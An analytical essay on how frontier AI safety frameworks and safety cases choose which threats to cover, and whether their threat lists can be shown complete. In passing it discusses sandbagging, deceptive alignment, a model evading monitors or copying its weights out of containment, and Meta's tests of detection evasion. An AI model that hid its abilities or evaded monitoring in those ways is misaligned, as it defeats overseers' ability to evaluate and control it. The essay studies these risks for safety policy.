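Proponents of a short list argue that lesser harms do limited damage, that slower ones leave time to respond, and that other company policies and laws already deal with both. If so, a frontier safety framework can safely omit these harms.

Persuasion, for example, creates many problems that OpenAI thinks need society-wide solutions. The company restricts political uses of its products, investigates influence operations, and has supported state bills on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. These measures could plausibly do more to counter propaganda than a test before release.

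OpenAI has a second document with a longer list, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Its risk categories include harmful manipulation and loss of control, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattack. When it announced the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

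The second document partly supports the argument, because a threat missing from one list may be on another. But OpenAI has set no levels of risk for harmful manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing models beforehand. That may be correct for influence operations, which depend on how people use a model over time, but under this approach no measured level of manipulative ability would prevent a release. To rely on the argument, a developer has to show that the other policy can control the harm. It also does not apply to a severe, sudden threat that is on no list.

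The argument from revision is that lists will contain mistakes, but developers can correct them. If developers keep looking for new threats and can add them before serious harm occurs, a threat missing today is a temporary problem. For example, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation that builds on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Researchers outside the companies also see value in flexibility. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares the frameworks with international risk management standards, calls the frameworks "agile". GovAI expects today's frameworks to become unfit for purpose, and welcomes Anthropic's willingness to keep changing its own.

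However, revising a list depends on warning, and the Frontier Model Forum says that the risks that belong in these frameworks "typically lack adequate warning signs before manifesting fully". The first clear evidence that a list omitted such a threat might be the catastrophe itself. Developers would have to search for missing threats instead of waiting for evidence, but the Forum reports only that "some developers" research unknown or emerging risks. Stelling and colleagues scored most of the twelve developers they assessed near zero on commitments to identify such risks.

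### Threats that nobody can yet test for

Measurability depends on what testers currently know how to do, whereas OpenAI's other four criteria describe the threat itself, including how severe it is and how quickly it does harm. If one threat had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and could be tested for reliably, and another had a 1% chance but no test, OpenAI's criteria would admit the first and exclude the second, even if they were otherwise alike.

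Some threats may be hard to test for because of what makes them dangerous. Sandbagging is the clearest case, since a model that can hide its abilities during a test can also hide its ability to sandbag. The Frontier Model Forum says that the risks of autonomous behaviour are "entirely novel" and have no established methods of assessment. Measurability is also a matter of degree. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds can be challenging even for biology, which is on all three companies' lists.

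OpenAI moved nuclear risks to its research list partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. Anthropic got around part of this problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, and the two organisations then began developing safeguards together. This suggests that outside help can let a company measure some threats it couldn't measure alone, though it doesn't mean that Anthropic can measure the whole nuclear risk.

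OpenAI's explanation also focuses on building a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes other dangers, in which AI helps malicious actors acquire nuclear materials or sabotage civilian facilities. A developer would need to consider separately whether it could test for these.

Defenders of short lists reply that threats without good tests go to a research track. This reasonably answers the charge that developers ignore them. There is also a case for waiting, because a threshold with a poor test could be worse than none if every model passed and the results reassured the developer. The industry is doing some of the research jointly. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop shared threat models and evaluations for nuclear and radiological risks, which the Forum calls urgent.

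The research track commits OpenAI to fairly little. Besides the work on threat models and measurement, OpenAI promises to review each category periodically, and its Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the evidence justifies recommending a policy change. OpenAI sets no deadline for producing a test, doesn't promise to test every new model in these categories, and names no finding that would automatically block a release. For long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, the extra safeguards it lists as potential responses apply only if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category, so a model that was dangerous solely because of an untracked ability would not trigger them.

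Progress since 2025 has been uneven. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI repeats its earlier explanation about nuclear weapons almost word for word and says it will continue its research. It has gone further on loss of control, with three tiers that describe a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive people and evade monitoring, but it still regards most of that scheme as exploratory. As of November 2026, OpenAI appears not to have moved any of the five Research Categories onto its tracked list.

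The disagreement is about what a developer should assume when it has no adequate test. In its tracked categories, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. For a threat on the research list, a developer without a test has no threshold to apply. Defenders of a short list can fairly object that extending the cautious assumption to every threat would be unworkable, since a developer without a test could never rule anything out and would have to treat each new model as dangerous.

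Developers have options between these extremes. A developer can adopt inexpensive safeguards without a test, as OpenAI does when it trains models to refuse help with nuclear weapons. It could also set a date by which it will either produce a test or explain publicly why it has not. It can also put a threat on its main list before the methods for measuring it are mature, as Google did when it gave harmful manipulation a Critical Capability Level while still calling its approach exploratory.

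### Cohere's reasons for leaving threats out

Most developers don't explain why a particular threat is missing from their lists. An exception is Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) describes how other developers set thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as those from radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. It then gives its reasons for not doing the same:

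1. Studies of whether these capabilities will arise and cause real harm are immature, and often lack clear threat models or developed methods.
2. Decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release should concern risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".
3. Therefore, Cohere does not base those decisions on thresholds for such capabilities.

Cohere's openness is useful because outsiders can check each step of its argument. The first premise had some merit when Cohere published it in February 2025. Cohere criticised research on biological weapons for looking mainly at access to information, neglecting the other steps in an attack, and not systematically comparing language models with other sources, such as the internet. These are fair criticisms of a study that claims to have measured the danger. However, they concern biology, and Cohere gives no comparable example for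 nuclear weapons or autonomy. Developers have also begun to test more of the steps in a biological attack. METR notes that Anthropic assessed how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet could automate the work of acquiring pathogens, and ran trials of how much the model helped novices.

The second premise is the larger problem. Weak studies leave the size of a risk uncertain, but this doesn't mean the risk is small. If developers waited until a danger was observable, they could not prepare for harms that had not yet occurred, which is much of the purpose of a frontier safety framework. OpenAI takes the opposite view, saying in its framework that new risks may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

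Cohere could have made a stronger argument from the way its customers use its models. It rates requests for malware as unlikely in business settings because companies control how their employees use such tools. It could make a similar argument about terrorists seeking nuclear advice, but it would have to consider attackers who steal a model and harm that a model causes without a malicious user. It would also have to rely heavily on its customers, because in fully private deployments it has no access to their data or computing environments.

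Cohere's release rule adds to the problem. The company considers a model safe and secure to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. This can catch a model that has become worse at refusing harmful requests. But a new ability to operate autonomously would be an improvement in capability, so the rule could miss it unless one of Cohere's existing tests treated it as a hazard.

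### Priority lists and safety claims

The arguments for a short list are mostly about how to use limited effort well, and they are persuasive on that question. They don't show that the threats left off the list are small. A developer can be right to address the risk of biological weapons first and still have no basis for saying that the total risk from its model is low.

Defenders of short lists often acknowledge that the lists are incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as an additional layer of scrutiny that typically covers "a narrow subset of risks". Anthropic says that its policy is not designed to be comprehensive. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had made it confident that they were safe to deploy "in the areas tracked". Because of that qualification, the statement needs evidence only about those areas.

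Google chose the domains where severe risk seemed most likely, which was a sensible way to set priorities. But it also uses that list to decide whether a model's overall risk is acceptable. If it concluded only that the risk is acceptable in those four domains, it would not need to assume anything about other domains.

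## The case that a list needs an argument for completeness

Safety engineers face a general version of this problem. Cassano and Maibaum, in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, ask whether this argument is properly formulated: engineers have mitigated all the identified hazards of a system, therefore the system is safe. The conclusion needs the further premise that every important hazard has been identified, and safety engineers expect a developer to justify that premise.

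### Why a safety case rests on hazard identification

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Feakins and colleagues take these definitions from an international standard and regard a hazardous event as roughly what AI researchers call a threat model. Engineers first describe the system and the setting where people will use it, then search for hazards. They assess, reduce and monitor the risk from each hazard they find, and explain in the safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the search misses a hazard, nobody assesses it or builds a safeguard against it.

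A safety case therefore has to justify the search for hazards as well as the safeguards against them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) requires it to show that engineers have identified all the hazards and sufficiently reduced the risk from each. Hawkins separates the risk argument, which explains how the engineers have controlled each hazard, from the confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust something the risk argument relies on, such as the list of hazards.

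His example is a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The manufacturer's running hazard log has three entries: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The risk argument is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use because the risk from each hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Hawkins then has the developers attack their own argument. They point out that the log may be incomplete, and they find that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions to the materials, which the log doesn't include.

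The developers add allergic reactions to the log and must now show that they have controlled this risk too. Because other hazards could still be missing, Hawkins also calls for a confidence argument about the search. It should show that the method was rigorous and clearly defined, that qualified people followed it, and that others thoroughly reviewed the results. A further argument should show that the manufacturer has a robust process for reporting new hazards after release, and that users know about it and have the tools to use it.

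Outsiders can check specific parts of this argument, such as the engineers' qualifications and the records of the review, though none of it proves that the log is complete. The example also shows how such an argument can fail. Engineers already knew about allergic reactions from earlier pumps, so a rigorous search should probably have found them. The omission is evidence that the search wasn't rigorous, even after the developers add the missing entry. They would also need to find out why they missed this hazard and whether they missed others for the same reason.

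### What frontier AI safety cases borrow and leave out

Feakins and colleagues compare this tradition with recent proposals for AI safety cases. They reconstruct the reasoning behind the proposals as follows:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries offer useful techniques that carry over to frontier AI.
3. Therefore, developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

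The second step supports the conclusion only if AI researchers carry the techniques over. Feakins and colleagues find that researchers have borrowed the term, the basic idea and the diagrams, but have paid too little attention to the risk management that should run from the start of development until the developer retires the system.

They compare an AI model with an aircraft. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. In much of the AI literature, by contrast, developers present a model as safe because they could not find problems when it was ready for release.

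Engineers who designed each part of an aircraft know a good deal about how it can fail, which gives them some reason to trust that their list of failures is complete. AI developers know less about how their models can fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers fit a model to data and have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. Closer attention to development would help, but AI developers would still have less reason than aircraft engineers to trust that their lists are complete.

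Feakins and colleagues also say it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes above a fixed severity. Feakins and colleagues ask how this limit would apply to goal misspecification, in which developers give a system an objective that differs from what they want. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, when someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or when the system is superintelligent and scheming. They also ask who should decide, which would matter to any regulator reviewing safety cases.

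A limit on severity is still a reasonable way to restrict a framework to catastrophes. But the limit applies to outcomes, and one hazard can produce both minor and severe outcomes. A badly specified goal might usually waste a customer's time and occasionally do enormous damage. A developer therefore has to work out what a hazard could lead to before excluding it as too minor.

In their own case study, Feakins and colleagues start from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They examine two hazardous events. One is CBRN capabilities, and the other is deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each event, they argue that the developer has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and they give evidence for each stage.

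They illustrate the underlying risk assessment with CBRN weapons. The capability comes from relevant information in the training data, and developers cannot remove all of it because the dataset is too large. Developers can use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this is imperfect, they can add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more. An inability argument would consider only whether the finished model could help a weapon-maker, whereas this approach also records where the danger came from and what the developer did about it.

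The case study goes deeper than a set of test results, but it doesn't solve the problem of completeness. Feakins and colleagues chose two of many possible hazardous events as an illustration. A developer that controlled both would still have to address the others before it could claim that its system would not lead to catastrophe.

### Where the cyber template has to be complete

The 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk is a useful test of the criticism, because they state most of their assumptions openly. When they divide a claim into parts, they usually attach a further claim that the parts are adequate or cover the whole. The question of completeness therefore comes up at several levels:

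| What must be complete or adequate | Support in the template |
|---|---|
| The division of overall risk into domains, such as cyber, CBRN and loss of control | Out of scope; developers would rely on third parties or a standard hazard analysis |
| The division of cyberattacks into conventional and novel | True by definition |
| The choice of threat models for conventional attacks | Work by recognised third parties, or outside validation |
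| The aspects of the proxy tasks to check: which tasks, and what score counts as dangerous | Assumed without evidence |
| The choice of ways to run the tests | Expert input |
| The reasons a test might understate a model's ability: insufficiently rigorous testers, or a model that underperforms on purpose | Assumed without evidence |

Only the division into conventional and novel attacks is logically guaranteed to be complete. The last row, for example, could be incomplete. Goemans and colleagues mention that a state might have better data than the testers for training a model to attack. The test would then understate what the state could do with the model, even if the testers were rigorous and the model performed as well as it could. They discuss this under insufficient rigour, but it doesn't fit well there.

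Declaring the top level out of scope was reasonable for a template offered as a proof of concept, but a developer using it for a real decision would have to cover that level.

Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring to deal with novel attacks, backed by procedures for revising the safety case and taking the model offline. They monitor the model, its uses after release and the wider threat landscape, drawing on information from government agencies and from networks in which companies share information about attacks.

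Feakins and colleagues object that this claim has evidence but no argument. Hawkins explains the difference using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's distinction between a claim, the data that support it, and the "warrant", which is the reason the data support the claim. Here the claim, as Feakins and colleagues quote it, is that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", and the data are that the developer has monitoring and two procedures. The warrant would have to explain why having monitoring and procedures means there is no such risk.

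The objection could seem to be only about notation, since Goemans and colleagues explain in their text why they chose monitoring. But writing out the missing argument shows how much it assumes:

1. Monitoring will detect a novel attack while the harm is still small.
2. The developer will then promptly restrict or withdraw the model.
3. This will stop the attack before it does unacceptable harm.
4. Therefore, the risk from novel attacks is acceptable.

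Goemans and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt all three premises. Harm could outpace the monitors, developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. They say that a full safety case should address these problems. Hawkins notes a further problem with the first premise, which is that effective monitoring depends on knowing what to monitor. Novel attacks don't resemble known ones, so a developer would have to watch for effects that many kinds of attack share, such as unexplained failures in computer systems, and some harm would already have occurred by the time those effects appeared.

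Even if this argument succeeded, its conclusion would be weaker than the claim Feakins and colleagues quote. It could show that novel attacks would do limited harm, but not that the model poses no risk of them.

Goemans and colleagues also noted in 2024 that earlier language models had not led to novel attacks. This was relevant evidence at the time, but it is less reassuring about a model as capable of cyberattack as OpenAI's Astra.

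Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. Some later work addresses it more directly. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, but makes this claim only for misalignment. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers build risk models, which trace the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. A safety case could then use these models as evidence that the developer has identified the key hazards. Hawkins's insulin pump example shows more clearly how to defend a whole list, although a pump, unlike a language model, has one main use.

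### What a completeness argument could contain

A developer could start by documenting how it looked for threats. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that the frameworks it examined mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several such methods, including fishbone diagrams, which work backwards from an event to its possible causes. The same paper observes that many frameworks focus mainly on a model's capabilities and tendencies, although risk can also come from the setting in which people use the model.

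A useful record would state who took part in the search, which settings they considered and why they stopped. A statement such as "We held a workshop with experts" gives an outsider little to assess. If two teams searched separately and the developer stopped only when neither could find anything new, an outsider could at least judge whether the teams were independent and how hard they had tried.

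A logical partition, meaning a division whose parts cover every possibility, can show which areas the search has to include. The split between conventional and novel attacks covers everything, but "novel" gives searchers little to investigate. A more informative division would separate harms that someone deliberately uses the model to cause from harms that nobody intends. This also covers every case, and searchers could study attackers and the help they need in the first part, and accidents and the model's own behaviour in the second. A developer whose list contained only misuse would see that the second part was empty. The developer would still have to identify particular threats in both parts, and could miss some.

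Independent reviewers, whether from another part of the company or from outside it, can look for what the developer overlooked. Hawkins says that they may know of contrary evidence from elsewhere and can spot unstated assumptions. Some outsiders have an advantage when the relevant knowledge is secret, which is why Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities.

If the developer asks reviewers only whether its staff ran the tests properly, the reviewers may never consider a threat that has no test. It would learn more by asking them to draw up their own list of threats before they see the developer's. Any differences would then need an explanation. Agreement between the lists would be mildly reassuring, but less so if everyone had relied on the same few papers.

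A record of exclusions would help readers distinguish threats that a developer considered and rejected from those it never thought of. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers justify exclusions with published research, openly described threat modelling or the endorsement of named experts. They gave little credit to a framework whose stated reason for leaving misalignment out of its usual procedure for identifying risks was its "exploratory nature". Readers can check even reasons as weak as Cohere's. Hawkins similarly advises developers to keep a record of challenges they have already answered, so that readers can see which problems the developers considered.

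Developers should also record the assumption behind each exclusion. Suppose a developer leaves out a threat because models cannot work unsupervised for more than an hour. If the developer records that reason, staff will know to reconsider the threat when a new model can work for a day. Staff who see only "low priority" may not notice that the reason no longer holds.

Finally, the developer has to allow for threats it hasn't found. The developer in the earlier example tolerates a 1% risk of catastrophe and has 0.5% left for unlisted threats. If a reviewer finds a missing threat with a risk of 0.2%, only 0.3% remains for the others. The developer must now show that the remaining unlisted threats fit within this smaller allowance, just after learning that its search was less thorough than it thought.

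Developers that don't use numbers can make an allowance by setting stricter limits for known threats, releasing a model in stages, or adopting safeguards that would help against many kinds of harm. Hawkins also recommends considering temporary restrictions, or even a halt to operations, while engineers assess a newly discovered problem. However, the size of any allowance needs to be justified. A developer that sets aside 0.5% because that is what it has left has not shown that unlisted threats will stay within that amount.

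### Whether this asks too much

Defenders of short lists can correctly reply that no industry proves its list of hazards complete, but Hawkins doesn't ask for proof. He describes safety arguments as mostly inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion probable but doesn't guarantee it. His confidence argument for the insulin pump aims only to show "sufficient confidence" that the log is complete. He also wants developers to concentrate on challenges that could seriously undermine the safety case rather than collect trivial ones. The standard is therefore a search that the developer can defend, and other industries can meet it.

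This standard also has a weakness. A good method is evidence of a complete list only if such methods usually find the important hazards. Pump manufacturers can check years of use for hazards that earlier searches missed. AI developers have much less experience to draw on, and Touzet and colleagues count the lack of historical data among the main obstacles to estimating AI risk. An equally careful search should therefore give an AI developer less confidence than a pump manufacturer. The developer could reasonably claim only moderate confidence and make a larger allowance for threats it has missed.

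A different objection is that a completeness argument could do harm. According to Touzet and colleagues, Leveson worried in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, in which authors look for evidence that a system is safe and unconsciously disregard evidence that it isn't. Touzet and colleagues also cite her in describing "argumentative closure", where a persuasive case for safety hides plausible failures that nobody has examined.

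Touzet and colleagues explain how this can happen. Someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed to argue credibly that a system is safe, whereas someone building risk scenarios looks for ways it could fail. Safety cases also often replace an untestable claim with a related testable one, so the finished document may describe the tests better than the danger. A completeness argument could make matters worse, since staff who read that the list is complete have less reason to keep looking for other risks.

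Both sides can cite the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Hawkins reports that Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found the aircraft's safety case had "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* treats the accident as a warning about organisations that write elaborate safety arguments while doing little to make their systems safe. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. The accident shows that a bad safety case can give false reassurance, but not how often a well-prepared one would do the same.

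In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011), Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore oil and gas in the UK, thinks that Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod example but accepts her concern about confirmation bias. To address it, he proposes that a capable regulator rigorously challenge each safety case. He cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that Britain's offshore safety case rules had improved hazard identification. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before they wrote a safety case.

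This is modest evidence that writing a safety case can encourage people to look for hazards. The review concerned perceived benefits, and Wilkinson agrees that rigorous studies are rare, partly because it is hard to show that a safety case prevented an accident. His answer also depends on a strong regulator, and an internal body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not one. An outside reviewer would provide a comparable check only if it had enough access to find omissions and enough authority to make the company respond.

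Even people who favour safety cases take confirmation bias seriously. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises but consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible. Hobbs, in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), says researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

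Another response is to give up safety cases and concentrate on evidence. Feakins and colleagues attribute this view to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse. They reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. The question of completeness remains under either approach. A developer could publish its search method, outside reviews and reasons for exclusions in an ordinary risk report. If it then concluded that overall risk was acceptable, it would still need to explain why it believed that no serious threat was missing.

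Touzet and colleagues report that Leveson's own remedy is to have authors try to show that the system is unsafe. Hawkins's method similarly requires developers to look for challenges each time they extend the argument. Clymer and colleagues go further and suggest that reviewers consider both the safety case and a separate "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

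That history is a good reason for caution about adopting risk cases in general. They could still be useful for finding omissions, because finding a missing threat is part of the job for someone writing a risk case, whereas it makes the job harder for someone writing a safety case.

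## The case for starting from outcomes, and the frameworks that do

A developer doesn't have to begin with a list of threats. It can begin with a harm it wants to prevent and divide up all the ways that harm could come about, as an engineer does with a fault tree. A threat that nobody has thought of still has a place in the division, and an empty branch shows the developer where it hasn't looked. The argument runs as follows:

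1. The developer names an outcome to prevent, such as an event that kills more than 1,000 people.
2. It divides the routes to that outcome into branches, so that every possible route falls into at least one.
3. It gives good reasons to think that the risk from all the branches together is acceptable.
4. Therefore, the risk of that outcome is acceptable.

Someone who argues from a list of threats needs evidence that the list is complete. In an argument that starts from outcomes, the second step can be true by definition if the developer divides the routes into cases such as "with human direction" and "without human direction". Each branch may still contain unknown threats, so the developer has to deal with them in the third step. A developer that has found no threats in a branch hasn't yet shown that the risk there is low, but it knows which part of its argument lacks evidence.

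The outcomes also form a list, and a developer could leave one out. For example, a list of only mass-casualty events wouldn't include a seizure of power in which few people died. But a list of outcomes is easier to settle than a list of threats. People can debate which outcomes to prevent without knowing how AI models work, whereas the threats depend on what each new model can do. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which took effect in April 2026, gives a similar reason for starting from outcomes: they are "more stable and enduring" than the capabilities of any one model.

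### An early version for AI

Clymer and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2024. A developer first describes the whole system it plans to deploy, including the people and software around its models, and the setting where the system will operate. It then replaces the claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with more specific claims, for example that the models won't develop weapons of mass destruction and that their weights will stay on the company's servers. The rest of the safety case argues for these claims.

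Some of them need dividing again. The developer can't show that the weights will stay on its servers without showing, among other things, that outsiders who lack meaningful help from an AI system won't steal them. This depends on the developer's security and the thieves' skill, so auditors can check it by trying to break in. Theft with an AI system's help needs a separate argument, because it also depends on how the models behave.

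Clymer and colleagues then divide the deployment, which may involve millions of copies of a model, into small groups called subsystems. One subsystem might be a model and the software that monitors it. Either a single subsystem causes the catastrophe without meaningful help from the others, or several cause it together, and these two cases again cover every possibility. But they can only give examples of the second case. Many models might attack at once before the developer can react, threaten to stop running hospitals or power grids, or pool their abilities to do research that none could do alone. They say this list is not comprehensive, so the method starts from the catastrophe but ends, like a fault tree, with the possibilities someone could think of. They modelled it on traditional techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, which may explain why it goes part by part once it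 reaches the subsystems.

They also suggest that developers could give each claim a probability and combine the results. If routes A and B could each lead to the same outcome, the combined probability is:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A, if B does not occur)] × [1 − P(B)]

If B stands for all the branches a developer has studied and A for those it hasn't, the formula has the same limit as a sum of listed risks, because the developer can't calculate a total without an estimate for A. The developer must either give a numerical estimate for the unstudied branches, which others can then question, or admit that the calculation is unfinished.

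Later researchers have mostly taken up other parts of the method. Feakins and colleagues report that staff at the UK's AI Security Institute built their templates on individual arguments from Clymer and colleagues, such as the inability argument that Goemans and colleagues used in their cyber template.

### Dividing a mass-casualty outcome

Suppose a developer wants to prevent any event that kills more than 1,000 people and would have been unlikely without its model's involvement. The developer could ask three questions about every such event.

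- Who acts? Either a person directs the acts that cause the deaths, or the model carries them out undirected. If there is such a person, they either work for the developer or they don't.
- Is serious harm the aim? For a person, this is a question about intention. For a model, the question is whether the harm serves an objective that the model is pursuing, or is a mistake or side effect.
- When does it happen? It happens either before the developer releases the model, which includes training, testing and use by its own staff, or afterwards.

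Three kinds of actor, two answers about the aim and two stages make twelve branches. Some events fit more than one branch, such as an employee helping a terrorist. Overlaps matter less than gaps because they can only make the total too high. The table shows where the current entries of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong, judging by the threats they describe.

| Who acts | Is serious harm the aim? | Before release | After release |
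|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the developer | Yes | Weapons and cyber entries, through measures against theft of the weights | Chemical and biological weapons (all three); cyberattack (OpenAI, Google); nuclear and radiological weapons (Google, with OpenAI doing research only); manipulation (Google) |
| Someone outside the developer | No | No entry | No entry |
| Someone inside the developer | Yes | Anthropic's recommendations for automated R&D | Anthropic's recommendations for automated R&D |
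| Someone inside the developer | No | No entry | No entry |
| The model, undirected | Yes | Misalignment (Anthropic); stealth and situational awareness (Google); several Research Categories (OpenAI) | The same entries |
| The model, undirected | No | No entry | No entry |

All the entries concern harm that someone intends or that serves a model's objective, and none is specifically about accidents. But accidents could also kill many people. A legitimate laboratory could follow a model's bad advice and release a pathogen. Or a power company could let a model run its grid, and a series of errors during a heatwave could cut off the electricity and kill 1,200 people.

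An empty branch doesn't prove that a serious threat is missing. A developer might reply that energy regulators already control the second risk, or that no power company would give a model so much authority without a backup. Either could be a good reason for leaving the branch empty. The table shows that the developer needs to give a reason, which a list of weapons and cyberattacks would not show.

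Automated AI research has no branch of its own because faster research doesn't directly kill anyone, but it could make events in every branch more likely or cause them to happen sooner. A developer could account for this by reassessing all twelve branches on the assumption that AI progress speeds up.

The division also hides some gaps. Nuclear and biological weapons belong to the same branch, so a developer that tracked only biological weapons would still have an entry there. Dividing the deaths by physical cause, such as infection, poisoning or radiation, would expose the missing nuclear threat. But that division alone could hide the lack of entries for accidents, since an infection can start by accident or by design. A gap is visible only when a whole branch is empty, which is a reason to try more than one division. However, combining the twelve branches above with seven causes of death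 would produce 84, and the developer would still need some method of finding the threats in each.

### How a wider list can still leave threats out

Several frameworks and laws now refer to outcomes or use broader wording than the early lists, but they widen coverage in different ways. A residual category covers every threat not named elsewhere, so it would include the power grid accident. A broad category covers many threats of one kind, such as sabotage by misaligned models, and would include the accident only if it were of that kind. An outcome definition specifies how bad an event must be. If it also limits which causes count, it depends on a list again and may exclude the accident, even though 1,200 people died.

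Wider wording also doesn't necessarily change what developers test. A company could replace "cyberattack" with "catastrophic harm through computer systems" and keep testing models on the same hacking puzzles.

### Meta's eight outcomes

Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, the company's first policy of this kind, was already organised around catastrophic outcomes. The 2026 version describes the method more fully. Meta identifies an outcome, works out scenarios that could lead to it, and identifies the capabilities and tendencies a model would need in each scenario. It then tests for these to judge whether the model could "substantially contribute" to the scenario.

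For example, one of the three cyber outcomes in Meta's framework is large-scale casualties or financial loss from the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software. In the scenario, a model cheaply finds flaws that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find. Meta first tests the model on simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and moves on to harder tests, such as exploiting a critical flaw in widely used software.

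This test is much like those a developer would write for a capability threshold, partly because Meta's outcomes already include the route to the harm. One outcome is the "proliferation of known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons" among people with low or moderate skill, which specifies the weapons and the people but not the number of deaths. Meta has eight outcomes: three for cyberattack, three for chemical and biological weapons, and two for loss of control. Mass death by any other route would match none of them, so Meta still depends on a list of routes to harm.

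Meta's rules for adding outcomes also resemble OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories. Meta requires an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It does not separately require that a risk be measurable, but it counts an outcome as plausible only if it can define a scenario that testers can simulate. This rules out much of what OpenAI's measurability criterion excludes.

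The 2025 version of Meta's framework shows that a developer can start from outcomes and still miss a category of risk. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised it for covering only misuse and neglecting AI agents, even though experts expected agents to be a major trend that year. Meta had started from particular outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. If it had started from a general outcome, such as mass death, and divided it by who acts, it would have found that its framework had nothing for a model acting without human direction. Meta added loss of control in April 2026, 14 months after it published the first version.

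The new entry is less like a list than the others. Meta thinks many of the harms an uncontrolled model might cause may be unforeseeable, so it doesn't try to name them all. It argues that many routes to such harm depend on the failure of the same few control mechanisms. It currently tests for threats to two of these, the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in operation. In one test, a model must complete an assigned task and a conflicting side task at the same time. If it does well enough at both, Meta checks whether it can also identify the monitoring system and avoid detection.

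This does change what the company tests. A deceptive model would probably have to get past the evaluations or the monitors before carrying out any plan, so these tests provide some evidence about plans that nobody has listed. However, Meta claims only that many routes depend on these mechanisms. It also names two other ways of losing control that it can't yet test for rigorously. People might become unable to understand or overrule an AI system's decisions, or a model might escape containment, for example by copying its weights elsewhere. The power grid accident could happen without any deception, so a model that would cause it might pass all these tests.

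Meta's "emerging" outcomes also include nuclear and radiological weapons, and harm from AI systems that control physical machinery, including drones and power grids. Meta describes how such a system could do harm by behaving maliciously or because someone attacked it, and gives an example of a test Meta might use in future. These outcomes have a status similar to that of OpenAI's Research Categories.

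One passage in the framework is close to a residual category. A model can reach Meta's Critical threshold through "novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". Meta would then continue development only after completing its risk assessments and validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. But the passage is part of a rule about models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta writes those scenarios itself. It's unclear whether the rule would apply to a danger Meta has no scenario for.

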